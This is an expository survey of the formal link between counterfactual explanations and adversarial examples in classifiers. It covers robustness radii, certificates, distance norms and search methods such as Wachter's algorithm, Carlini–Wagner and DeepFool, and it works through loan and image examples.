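# Counterfactual explanations and adversarial robustness in classifiers: the formal correspondence and its limits

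## Counterfactual explanations, adversarial examples and certificates

A counterfactual explanation tells a person how the inputs to an automated decision would have had to differ for the decision to be different. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. Counterfactual explanations come from work on accountability and data protection, and adversarial examples come from computer security, but researchers can find both by searching for the smallest change to an input that changes the system's answer. Robustness certification tries to prove that this smallest change is at least a stated size.

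### Classifiers, boundaries and distances

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to every input. In the simplest case, it computes a score and compares it with a threshold. Suppose a bank scores applicants by taking their annual income in thousands of pounds and subtracting five for every open loan, and lends if the score reaches 40. Someone with £30,000 a year and one open loan scores 25, so the bank refuses. The inputs that score exactly 40 form the decision boundary, which for this rule is a straight line. For a neural network, the boundary is a complicated surface in a space with one dimension for each input feature. A classifier with many labels, such as one that names the object in a photograph, computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so its boundaries lie where the top two scores tie.

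A flip is any input that the classifier labels differently from the original. For the applicant, flips include an income of £45,000 with the loan still open, £40,000 with the loan paid off, and £1,000,000 with ten loans. A nearest counterfactual is a flip at the smallest possible distance from the original, so which flip is nearest depends on the distance measure. The table compares the first two flips under five common measures, with income in thousands of pounds.

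| Distance | Rule | £45,000, one loan | £40,000, no loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features changed (l0) | count the features that differ | 1 | 2 |
| l1 (Manhattan) | add up the sizes of the changes | 15 | 11 |
| l2 (Euclidean) | square the changes, add them, take the root | 15 | 10.05 |
| l∞ | take the largest single change | 15 | 10 |
| Weighted l1 | divide each change by the feature's typical spread, then add | 1.5 | 2 |

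Under l1 the loan-free counterfactual is nearer, but that ranking depends on the units. If income is measured in tens of thousands of pounds, the two l1 distances become 1.5 and 2, which reverses the order. The weighted version removes this dependence by dividing each feature's change by that feature's spread. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, recommend it as a sensible first choice, with the median absolute deviation as the measure of spread. Suppose five past applicants earned 22, 30, 35, 45 and 60 thousand pounds. The median is 35, the distances from it are 13, 5, 0, 10 and 25, and the median of those distances is 10. A change of 15 thousand in income therefore counts as 1.5. If the same calculation gives 1 for open loans, paying off one loan counts as 1.

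The choice of distance can matter a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and law school entrance exam (LSAT) score. They then asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be exactly average. One student had a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39. Unweighted squared Euclidean distance gave a counterfactual with a GPA of 1.5 and an almost unchanged LSAT score, because GPAs span a much narrower range than LSAT scores, so even a large change in GPA adds little to the distance. For another student it gave a GPA of −1.6, which is impossible. Weighted l1 distance left the first student's GPA unchanged and lowered the LSAT score to 34.

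In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, raising every pixel by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 under l∞, 0.28 under l2 and 7.84 under l1, and it alters all 784 features. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 under all three norms and alters one feature. People who want an invisible alteration will therefore use l∞ or l2, and people who want a short explanation will prefer l1 or a count of changed features. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) bases the choice between l2 and l1 on this difference, because l2 favours small changes spread over all features and l1 favours changing few.

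### A refused loan

In the standard example of a counterfactual explanation, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. Wachter and colleagues define such an explanation as a statement that the system returned one score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had had different values and everything else had stayed the same. They add that an ideal explanation changes the values as little as possible.

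Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, traces that last clause to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On their account, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. The nearest flip corresponds to that closest world. Several flips can tie for nearest, and on a strict reading one then has to consider all of them. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) state this requirement in logic in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*.

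Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a person understand a decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better one. None of these requires the bank to disclose how its system works, which would hardly help a layperson anyway if the system were a network with millions of internal variables. The law school network illustrates how someone might contest a decision. Its predictions depended on race, and for both Black students among the five published examples, the counterfactual included being white, which is evidence that race affected the prediction. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race played no part, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

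The nearest counterfactual may not be the most useful one for changing an outcome. Wachter and colleagues concede that several different counterfactuals can help a person more than the single closest, for instance when the closest one changes something the person cannot change. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) builds this concern into its definition, which requires changing the output with the least real-world effort. Using counterfactuals to turn an unfavourable decision into a favourable one is usually called recourse.

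European law has since given the refused applicant some right to an explanation. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right of this kind. Later, a mobile operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. According to the judgment in her case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the scoring company had told her little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision, and that disclosing an algorithm would not be enough. Its summary of the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. The ruling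 permits this kind of explanation more than it requires it, and it does not ask specifically for the smallest change that would reverse the decision, but the information is of the same kind as a counterfactual explanation provides.

### An altered image

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, date early attacks using adversarial examples to 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. The modern literature began in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues took images that a deep neural network classified correctly and altered them so slightly that a person could not see the difference. The network gave the altered images other labels. Szegedy and colleagues found these alterations by minimising the l2 size of the change, subject to the network assigning a label they had chosen,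 and they called the altered images "adversarial examples", a term they coined. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar method in the same year.

People found this disturbing because a change nobody can see leaves the picture showing what it showed before. Its true label, the one it ought to have by human judgement or by fact, is therefore unchanged, so the network's new answer must be wrong. In the strict sense, an adversarial example is a flip close to the original that the classifier gives a label other than its true one. The same inference doesn't work for the loan, because an applicant with £15,000 more a year is a different credit risk, and the bank may well be right both times.

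Security researchers wanted the nearest flip mainly as a measure of a classifier's weakness. The smaller the change needed, the harder it is to notice and the more fragile the classifier. Attackers often don't look for the smallest change. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without optimising anything. The nearest flip is therefore better understood as a worst case for defenders to plan against than as a description of what attackers usually do.

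DeepFool, a well-known attack on image classifiers, looks for the smallest change to an image that changes its classification. Wachter and colleagues called the result "a counterfactual by a different name", but they had reservations about the distances that attackers use and about whether the altered images are realistic. Others have since disputed whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) describes the puzzle that one method seems to offer both a promising way to explain a network's decisions to anyone and a demonstration that those decisions are inexplicably brittle. Researchers have continued to combine the techniques. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes counterfactuals for images with attacks carried out in a latent space, a model's compressed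 internal representation of images.

### What a certificate promises

Finding a flip shows that a classifier can change its answer near an input. Ruling out nearby flips requires a certificate, which is a proof that none lies within a stated distance of the input.

For the refused applicant, such a proof is short and doesn't require testing any altered applications. Suppose that neither income (in thousands) nor the number of loans changes by more than d, so that the l∞ distance is at most d. The change in income then adds at most d to the score and the change in loans adds at most 5d, for a total of at most 6d. The applicant is 15 points short, so the refusal stands for any d below 2.5.

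The robustness radius is the distance from an input to its nearest flip. For this applicant it is 10 under l∞, as the table shows. The certificate of 2.5 is correct but far from tight, because the proof does not use the fact that the number of loans must be a non-negative whole number. Any flip gives an upper bound on the radius. Someone who has found only the £45,000 flip knows that the radius is at most 15, and the certificate shows that it is at least 2.5.

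A failed attack gives neither bound. If someone submits three hundred altered applications, all within distance 5, and the bank rejects every one, we know the outcome only for those three hundred. With 784 pixels instead of two features, it is infeasible to try every alteration, and a better search may succeed where a weaker one failed. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. For example, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, and Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen defences.

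Certificates avoid this cycle. Formal verification analyses the network itself mathematically, but requires a great deal of computation for large networks. Randomised smoothing replaces the classifier with one that returns the original's most likely answer under random noise. The new classifier has a provable l2 guarantee but is usually somewhat less accurate. Neither method can establish that the certified label is correct, so the applicant might still have repaid the loan in full even though the bank's refusal is provably stable within 2.5.

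### Counterfactuals without a causal model

In a more demanding sense, "counterfactual" refers to what would have happened in the world had something been different. Judea Pearl defines such counterfactuals through equations for the mechanisms that link the variables, so a change in one variable carries through to the others. Suppose the applicant can reach £45,000 only by taking a course, and must borrow to pay for it. In a causal model, the higher income then comes with a second open loan, the score is 35, and the bank refuses again.

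A counterfactual explanation in the sense of Wachter and colleagues describes a different input to the same fixed classifier. It holds the other features constant, ignoring any effect the change would have on them, and they acknowledge that this treats the variables as independent. They avoid causal models because accurate ones are hard to build and harder to explain, and an applicant who only wants to check whether the bank recorded the wrong income does not need one. *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) likewise distinguishes ordinary counterfactual explanations, which disregard causal relationships, from causal recourse. The comparison with adversarial examples relies on the non-causal sense, because an adversarial example is also just a different input to the same classifier.

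What do counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples formally have in common, and under which assumptions about distances and permitted changes? How do methods that find the nearest differently classified input, or compute its distance, help with certification? Where does the correspondence fail, so that a result about attacks no longer holds for explanations, or an explanation is useless as advice?

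## The shared minimisation problem

Let f be a classifier, x an input and d a distance. The robustness radius of x is

r(x) = inf { d(x, x') : f(x') ≠ f(x) }.

Here inf is the infimum, the greatest number no larger than any distance in the braces. If some flip lies at exactly that distance, the infimum is also the minimum, and that flip is a nearest counterfactual. If the classifier gives every input the same label, there are no flips, and r(x) counts as infinite.

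Research on attacks and research on explanations both use this definition. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, call r(x) the adversarial robustness of the classifier at x. Xu and Wu (2024), in *Weak Robust Compatibility Between Learning Algorithms and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Algorithms*, call the closest input that the classifier labels differently the optimal counterfactual example, and interpret its distance from x as "explanatory strength". Browne and Swift pose counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as the same constrained problem and conclude that the two are "formally equivalent".

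The formula compares the classifier's outputs with each other, not with the true label, so, as Etmann and colleagues point out, one can estimate r(x) even for unlabelled images. Some work on attacks does use the true label. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, look for the closest input that the classifier gives a label other than the true label of x. This is the same problem when the classifier gets x right. If it gets x wrong, x itself meets the condition, so their distance is 0 however far x is from the nearest input with a different predicted label.

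### Certificates and counterfactuals

A certificate at distance ε guarantees that every input within ε of x has the same label as x, which is true exactly when no counterfactual lies within ε of x.

The assertion is true when ε is smaller than the robustness radius r(x) and false when ε is larger. If ε is smaller, no flip lies within ε, because every flip is at least r(x) away. If ε is larger, some flip is closer than ε, because r(x) is the greatest lower bound on the distances to flips and ε exceeds it. At ε = r(x), the answer depends on whether a flip lies at exactly that distance. *Generalizability vs. Counterfactual Explainability Trade-Off* (2025) describes this geometrically: the open ball around x that just reaches the boundary contains no counterfactuals, so all those within a larger distance ε lie in the shell between the ball's radius and ε.

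A counterfactual at distance 3 therefore refutes every certificate for a distance of 3 or more, regardless of who found it or why. A certificate at distance 2 shows that every counterfactual explanation for x changes it by more than 2. The equivalence is about which claims are true, and a particular method may still fail to prove a true claim.

The same equivalence turns a question about distance into a series of yes-or-no questions. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025) studies classifiers that label an input by the most similar stored examples, and considers whether any differently labelled input lies within a given distance. Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, state the problem both as a minimisation and as a yes-or-no question. One can recover the distance by repeatedly halving the interval that must contain it. If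 a flip is known at distance 4, ten answers narrow the interval to about 0.004. Tjeng and colleagues make the same observation about certificates.

A search can also stop early and still give upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) divides the input space into regions and proves for some of them that every input inside has the desired label. The distance to the nearest such region is the upper bound, and the distance to the nearest undecided region gives the lower bound. If no undecided region is closer than the counterfactual already found, that counterfactual is provably the nearest.

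The radius is a worst-case measure, so it gives only the distance to the nearest input with a different label. Sharma and colleagues used the distance between inputs and their counterfactuals to score a model's robustness, as *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) recounts. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) argues that this distance is not enough when the concern is ordinary disturbances rather than attacks. Suppose one input has a long straight boundary at distance 2, and another has only a small pocket of differently labelled inputs at distance 2. Their radii are equal, but random measurement errors will change the label more often for the input near the straight boundary.

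### The distance for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, r(x) has an exact formula. Suppose a second bank computes the score 3x1 + 4x2 − 20, where x1 is annual income in tens of thousands of pounds and x2 is years in the current job, and lends if the score is at least 0. An applicant who earns £20,000 a year and has been in the job for one year is the input (2, 1). The score is 6 + 4 − 20 = −10, so the bank refuses.

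Write the score as w·x + b, where w is the list of weights, here (3, 4), b is −20, and w·x means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, so the applicant needs w·δ to be at least 10. The dual norm of w, as Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, define it, is the largest value that w·u can take, ignoring its sign, when the change u has size at most 1. A change of size t therefore raises the score by at most t times the dual norm, and a change in the best direction raises it by exactly that amount. The smallest sufficient size is

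r(x) = |score| / (dual norm of w).

The dual norm depends on how we measure the change:

- Under l1, a total change of 1 achieves most if all of it goes to the feature with the largest weight. The dual norm is that weight, 4.
- Under l∞, every feature can change by 1 at once, so the dual norm is the sum of the weights without their signs, 7.
- Under l2, it is best to change each feature in proportion to its weight. The dual norm is the ordinary length of w, which is √(9 + 16) = 5.

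*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the formula for every lp norm with p at least 1, and the nearest point on the boundary, crediting the result to Melachrinoudis (1997). For the refused applicant, the formula gives the following.

| Distance | r(x) | Change in (x1, x2) | New input |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 10/4 = 2.5 | (0, +2.5) | (2, 3.5) |
| l2 | 10/5 = 2 | (+1.2, +1.6) | (3.2, 2.6) |
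| l∞ | 10/7 ≈ 1.43 | (+1.43, +1.43) | (3.43, 2.43) |

Each new input comes from the same classifier and formula and scores 0, up to rounding, so the bank would lend. The l1 answer reads like an explanation, since it says that the applicant would have got the loan with two and a half more years in the job. The l∞ answer changes everything a little, adding about £14,300 to income and 17 months to time in the job. This is harder to give a person as a reason, but an attacker who wants no single change to stand out would choose it.

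The contrast is mild with two features but grows with the number of features. Suppose a linear classifier for images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 weights, each 1 or −1, and gives an image a score of −10. Under l∞ the radius is 10/784, so changing every pixel by about 0.013 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 is enough to reach the decision boundary, and hardly anyone would notice the change. Under l1 the radius is 10, so switching ten pixels between black and white is enough if their original values allow it, but anyone would notice.

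Neural networks show a similar pattern. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) computes the smallest changes that make a small network score a handwritten 9 at least as highly as a 4. The changes are concentrated in a few pixels under l1 but not under l∞.

For a neural network, however, the formula is usually only an approximation. It replaces the weights with the gradient at x, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature. Etmann and colleagues show that the result is exact if the scores are linear around x as far out as the nearest flip. Many networks are linear in pieces, but the pieces are typically too small for this. Even so, their linear estimates on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were fairly close to the distances that attacks found. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) uses the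 same kind of approximation as a proxy for the change needed to alter a prediction.

The linear estimate of the distance to the decision boundary can be too large or too small. If the score is x² − 4, then at x = 1 its value is −3 and its slope is 2, so the estimate is 1.5, but the label changes at x = 2, a distance of 1. If the score is √x − 2, the estimate at x = 1 is 2, but the true distance is 3. The estimate therefore does not certify that all closer points keep the same label, and a step of that length may not change the label.

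### When no flip is the nearest

The second bank lends at a score of exactly 0, so the new inputs in the table are flips. An applicant with £40,000 a year and three years in the job scores 12 + 12 − 20 = 4 and gets the loan, so a flip must score below 0. Under l2 the boundary is 4/5 = 0.8 away, but an input on the boundary scores 0 and still gets the loan. There are flips at distances 0.81, 0.801, 0.8001 and so on, arbitrarily close to 0.8, so the radius is 0.8 but there is no nearest counterfactual. An applicant who scores exactly 0 has a radius of 0 and also has no nearest counterfactual.

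Freiesleben writes that a counterfactual, meaning a closest flip, exists whenever any flip exists, but this is not true in every case. With continuous features and the norms above, it holds if the set of flips includes its own boundary. It also holds if features come in fixed steps, such as whole pounds and whole months, because then only finitely many inputs lie within any given distance. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) avoids the problem by assuming that inputs on the boundary take the new label. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* instead requires an attack to go strictly past the boundary. For a linear classifier, both conventions give the same value of r(x), so the choice affects a certificate only at that exact distance.

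If features are continuous and unrestricted, a nearest counterfactual always lies on the boundary, because otherwise a slightly shorter move in the same direction would also flip the decision. If features can change only in fixed steps, a nearest counterfactual can lie past the boundary. Suppose the bank's form accepts only whole years and income in multiples of £10,000. The refused applicant then has two nearest counterfactuals under l2, both at distance √5 ≈ 2.24. Adding £20,000 and one year gives a score of 0, which is on the boundary, while adding £10,000 and two years gives a score of 1, which is past it.

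Ties like this leave r(x) unchanged, because the tied flips are all at distance r(x) from x. Xu and Wu use this to measure the stability of explanations. A slight change in x may move its nearest counterfactual to a distant part of the boundary while barely changing the distance between them, so they propose comparing distances rather than locations.

The distance r(x) is stable for every classifier, provided that d obeys the triangle inequality (a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one). If x and y have the same label, a flip at distance D from x is also a flip for y, and it is at most D + d(x, y) away from y. The same holds with x and y exchanged, so r(x) and r(y) differ by at most d(x, y). If x and y have different labels, each is a flip for the other, so neither radius exceeds d(x, y). A certificate of 2 at x therefore gives a certificate of 1.9 at every input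 within 0.1 of x, without further computation.

### A chosen label or any other label

A refused applicant wants a particular new label, and an attacker may too. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) fixes the new label in advance and requires every pixel to stay between 0 and 1. With only two labels, asking for the other one is the same as asking for any flip. With more labels, r(x → j) is the distance from x to the nearest input with label j. Every flip leads to some label other than f(x), so r(x) is the smallest r(x → j) over all j ≠ f(x).

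The distance from x to any input classified as a chosen other label is therefore an upper bound on r(x), while a certificate has to rule out every other label within the certified distance. Even if someone proves that no image within 0.1 of a handwritten 9 is classified as a 4, an image in that range may still be classified as a 7.

The nearest flip may not be to the label with the second-highest score. Suppose a linear classifier gives labels A, B and C the scores 5, 4 and 3, so A leads B by 1 and C by 2. Etmann and colleagues show that the l2 distance to the nearest flip is found by dividing each lead by the length of the difference between the two labels' weights and taking the smallest result. If that length is 0.5 for A and B and 4 for A and C, then B catches up with A at distance 2, but C, the label with the lowest score, does so at distance 0.5. In the experiment with the handwritten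 9, *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* chose the second-likeliest label as the target, so its result is an upper bound that may exceed the radius.

### Restricting the permitted inputs

The minimisation so far allows any input, but explanations and attacks both usually restrict which inputs are allowed. Mohammadi and colleagues require a counterfactual to be plausible and actionable, so that, for example, a person's age can only go up. Tjeng and colleagues require an altered image to have valid pixel values. In each case we minimise over a permitted set P and write r(x; P) for the resulting distance.

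If the permitted set P is part of a larger set Q, then r(x; P) is at least r(x; Q), because Q contains every flip in P and may contain closer ones. For example, if the refused applicant can change only income, the score has to rise by 10 at 3 points per unit. This requires a change of 10/3 ≈ 3.33, or about £33,300 a year, under all three norms, compared with distances of 2.5, 2 and 1.43 without the restriction.

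The law school example from Wachter and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but an unrestricted search produced values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice, with race fixed first at 0 and then at 1, and kept the closer result. For the student with a GPA of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, the unrestricted counterfactual had a GPA of 3.0, the same LSAT score and a race of 0.3. The restricted counterfactual had a GPA of 1.5. Based on the published figures, the squared Euclidean distance from the student's original data is about 0.10 for the unrestricted counterfactual and 2.92 for the restricted one. The strange advice to halve one's GPA resulted from ruling out a small but meaningless change in race.

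*ElliCE* (2026) applies the same argument to a different kind of restriction. It looks for counterfactuals that keep their new label under every model in a set of models that perform about equally well. Enlarging that set leaves fewer acceptable counterfactuals, and *ElliCE* proves that the distance strictly increases under mild conditions.

A certificate that covers all inputs therefore also covers any permitted set, but one that covers only the permitted inputs may fail outside that set. If only income can change, no flip lies within distance 3 of the refused applicant, but if years in the job can change too, there is one at distance 2.5. Counterfactuals carry over in the opposite direction, from the permitted set to all inputs. A permitted flip is still a flip when all inputs are allowed, so it gives an upper bound on both distances, but a flip outside the permitted set gives no bound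 on the distance to the nearest permitted one.

This explains the gap at the first bank between the certificate of 2.5 and the radius of 10. Over all inputs, 2.5 is the exact l∞ distance, but the input that flips the decision at that distance has −1.5 loans, which is impossible. A certificate from security research can therefore guarantee that no change smaller than the certified distance would have been enough, but the change a person needs may be several times larger.

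### A constraint or a penalty

The problem so far has been to minimise the distance subject to a constraint, namely that the label changes. Many methods turn the constraint into a penalty, because it is easier to minimise a single quantity. Wachter and colleagues minimise

λ (score(x') − target)² + d(x, x'),

where λ sets how heavily a missed target counts, and they increase λ until the score is close enough to the target. Freiesleben presents a general version of this formula as the common origin of counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples.

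The penalised and constrained problems can have different solutions. For the second bank's refused applicant, with squared l2 distance and a target score of 0, the best direction is still that of the weights, and moving a distance t in that direction gives a score of 5t − 10. Minimising λ(5t − 10)² + t² gives t = 50λ/(1 + 25λ).

| λ | Distance moved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.923 | −0.385 |
| 10 | 1.992 | −0.040 |
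| 100 | 1.9992 | −0.004 |

The distance approaches the correct value of 2 as λ grows, but for every finite λ the score is still below 0 and the bank still refuses. These inputs are not flips, so their distances are not upper bounds on r(x). One has to move slightly further, or aim for a score slightly above the threshold, and then check the label. Such small mismatches also appear in published explanations. In a second experiment, on predicting diabetes, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give a patient a risk score of 0.5, and their published explanations gave scores of 0.51.

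Szegedy and colleagues also used a penalty. They minimised the size of the change multiplied by a constant c, plus the network's loss for the chosen label, which is small when the network gives that label. They repeated this for different values of c. They note that this would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so the resulting image may get the chosen label but be further from the original than the nearest image that does.

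## Searching for a nearby flip

The exact formula for r(x) covers only linear classifiers. For a neural network, people usually search for a flip with gradient descent, the same technique that trains the network. In training, gradient descent calculates how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this thousands of times. A search for a flip keeps the weights fixed and moves the input in small steps instead.

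Wachter's algorithm, the Carlini–Wagner attack and DeepFool are well-known early methods of this kind. Wachter's algorithm produces explanations and the other two produce attacks, but with suitable settings all three give the same answer on a linear score.

### Three early methods

Wachter and colleagues minimise their penalised objective, λ(score(x') − target)² + d(x, x'), using Adam, a variant of gradient descent. They report that any optimiser able to train the classifier seems to work equally well. Because the search can get stuck in a local minimum, they run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional explanations.

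Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the new label in advance, as Szegedy and colleagues did, and minimise

d(x, x') + c · g(x').

For l2 attacks, d is the squared distance. The term g is the chosen label's shortfall, which is the highest score among the other labels minus the chosen label's score, or 0 if the chosen label's score is at least as high. If the chosen label scores 3 and the best of the others scores 5, the shortfall is 2. Unlike Wachter's squared error, the shortfall does not penalise an input that goes past the target. Attackers who want a confident misclassification can set an optional parameter, κ, which makes the attack continue until the chosen label's score exceeds the next highest by κ.

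Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of g and found that the best and worst differed in quality by a factor of three. Some versions that use the network's probabilities instead of its raw scores did badly. When the network gives its answer a probability near 1, a small change to the image hardly affects the probabilities, so the search needs a very large c to start moving, averaging a million for one version. Once the image has changed a little, the probabilities respond quickly, and with the same c the distance has almost no effect on the search.

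The attack also has to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each pixel as (tanh(v) + 1)/2 and search over v, which can take any value. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel is always valid. They use repeated bisection to find the smallest c that produces the chosen label. In 70% of their test cases, the resulting change was within 5% of the best they could get with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%. They then round each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels that an image file can store. If rounding undoes the change, they adjust single pixels until the image has the chosen label again.

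*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) has no weight to tune. It treats the classifier as linear around the current input, steps to where that approximation puts the boundary, and repeats from there until the label changes. With several labels, it computes the distance to each label's approximate boundary and steps to the closest. The steps can converge on the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the total change by 1.02 at the end.

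With the score √x − 2, the label changes at x = 4. Starting from x = 1, DeepFool steps to x = 3, then to 3.93 and then to 3.9997. It then adds 2% to the total change and reaches x = 4.06, a flip at distance 3.06 when the boundary is 3 away. With the score x² − 4, the first step from x = 1 lands well past the boundary, so DeepFool stops at a distance of 1.53, although the label changes at a distance of 1. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not find the smallest change.

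DeepFool was much faster than the method of Szegedy and colleagues. On one network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it took 1.1 seconds per image instead of more than 50 and found slightly smaller changes. The Carlini–Wagner l2 attack found even smaller changes but was typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks. On ImageNet, with any new label allowed, its average l2 change was 0.32, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool.

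### Which term carries the weight

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compare these methods mathematically. They write Wachter's objective as

(score(x') − target)² + λ d(x, x'),

which puts λ on the distance, where Wachter and colleagues had put it on the prediction error. Dividing the whole expression by λ gives the original form with a weight of 1/λ, and dividing by a constant doesn't change which input is best. The two versions are therefore equivalent, but one has to move λ in opposite directions.

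| Source | Quantity to minimise | If the label has not changed |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues | c × distance + loss | lower c |
| Wachter and colleagues | λ × squared error + distance | raise λ |
| Carlini and Wagner | distance + c × shortfall | raise c |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | squared error + λ × distance | lower λ |

Pawelczyk and colleagues keep Wachter's instruction to increase λ until the score reaches the target, but their version puts λ on the distance, so reaching the target requires decreasing it. The second bank's refused applicant starts with a score of −10 and needs 0. Setting λ = 1 gives a score of −0.38 in either version. In Pawelczyk's version, raising λ to 10 moves the score further from the target, to −2.86, and lowering it to 0.1 brings the score to −0.04.

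### When the methods agree

From here on, λ multiplies the distance. For a linear score with weights w and squared l2 distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues show that Wachter's algorithm changes the input by

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖²),

where m is the target minus the current score and ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of w. The change points along w because any sideways movement would add distance without affecting the score. It closes a fraction ‖w‖²/(λ + ‖w‖²) of the gap between the current score and the target, which is always less than all of it.

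The refused applicant has m = 10, w = (3, 4) and ‖w‖² = 25. With λ = 1, the change is (1.15, 1.54), which closes 25/26 of the gap, not quite enough to flip the decision. As λ approaches 0, the change approaches 10w/25 = (1.2, 1.6), which leads to the nearest counterfactual under l2.

DeepFool's step for a linear score is −score × w/‖w‖², which is also (1.2, 1.6) for this applicant. If Wachter's algorithm aims for a score of 0, its result is 0.077 from DeepFool's at λ = 1 and 0.008 away at λ = 0.1, before DeepFool adds its final 2%. This gap vanishes as λ goes to 0. If Wachter's algorithm aims for a score of 1, to be safely past the threshold, the gap approaches 1/‖w‖ = 0.2 instead.

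For the Carlini–Wagner attack, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive a change of c·w, which equals the limit of Wachter's algorithm when c = m/‖w‖², or 0.4 for the applicant. Their formula is correct only up to the point where the label changes. At c = 0.3 the change has length 1.5 and the score is still −2.5. At c = 1 the formula would give a change of length 5, but the attack's objective is smallest at length 2, because the shortfall is then zero and going further only adds distance. The Carlini–Wagner objective therefore has exactly the right solution for every c of at least 0.4, whereas Wachter's squared error reaches that solution only in the limit.

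Pawelczyk and colleagues also give upper bounds on how far apart the results can be for any λ and c. For Wachter's algorithm and the Carlini–Wagner attack, the distance is at most

‖ (m/λ) (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI ‖ · ‖w‖.

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, wwᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the weights, and the size of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The bound for DeepFool has the same form, with −score/‖w‖² in place of c. These bounds can be very loose. For the applicant, with λ = 1 and c = 0.4, both are 48, while the actual gap is 0.077. They also grow without limit as λ goes to 0, because they allow for movement at right angles to w, although neither method moves in those directions. The equivalence therefore follows from the formulas for δ, not from the bounds.

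In a 2021 preprint with the same title, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues state that the methods coincide exactly at a finite "optimal" value, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). For the applicant, this value is 25/24. Putting it into the formula for δ gives a score of −0.4, so the bank still refuses. The published version replaces this value with the limit.

### Searching among plausible inputs

All three methods can combine features in ways that no real applicant would. Two others, C-CHVAE for explanations and natural adversarial examples for attacks, try to avoid this by searching through a generative model, which learns from data how to produce similar examples. Its decoder G turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into an input, and an encoder turns an input into its code. As Pawelczyk and colleagues describe them, both methods encode x as z and then solve

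minimise ‖z' − z‖ subject to f(G(z')) ≠ f(x).

Suppose that among the second bank's past applicants, income rises by £20,000 with every year in the job, and a generative model has learned this pattern. The model represents each applicant by a single number z, which it decodes as an income of 2z (in tens of thousands of pounds) and z years in the job. The refused applicant, with £20,000 and one year, has z = 1. A decoded input scores 6z + 4z − 20, which reaches 0 at z = 2, so the search returns an income of £40,000 and two years in the job. This input is 2.24 away from the applicant under l2, compared with 2 for the unrestricted search, but it follows the pattern in the data.

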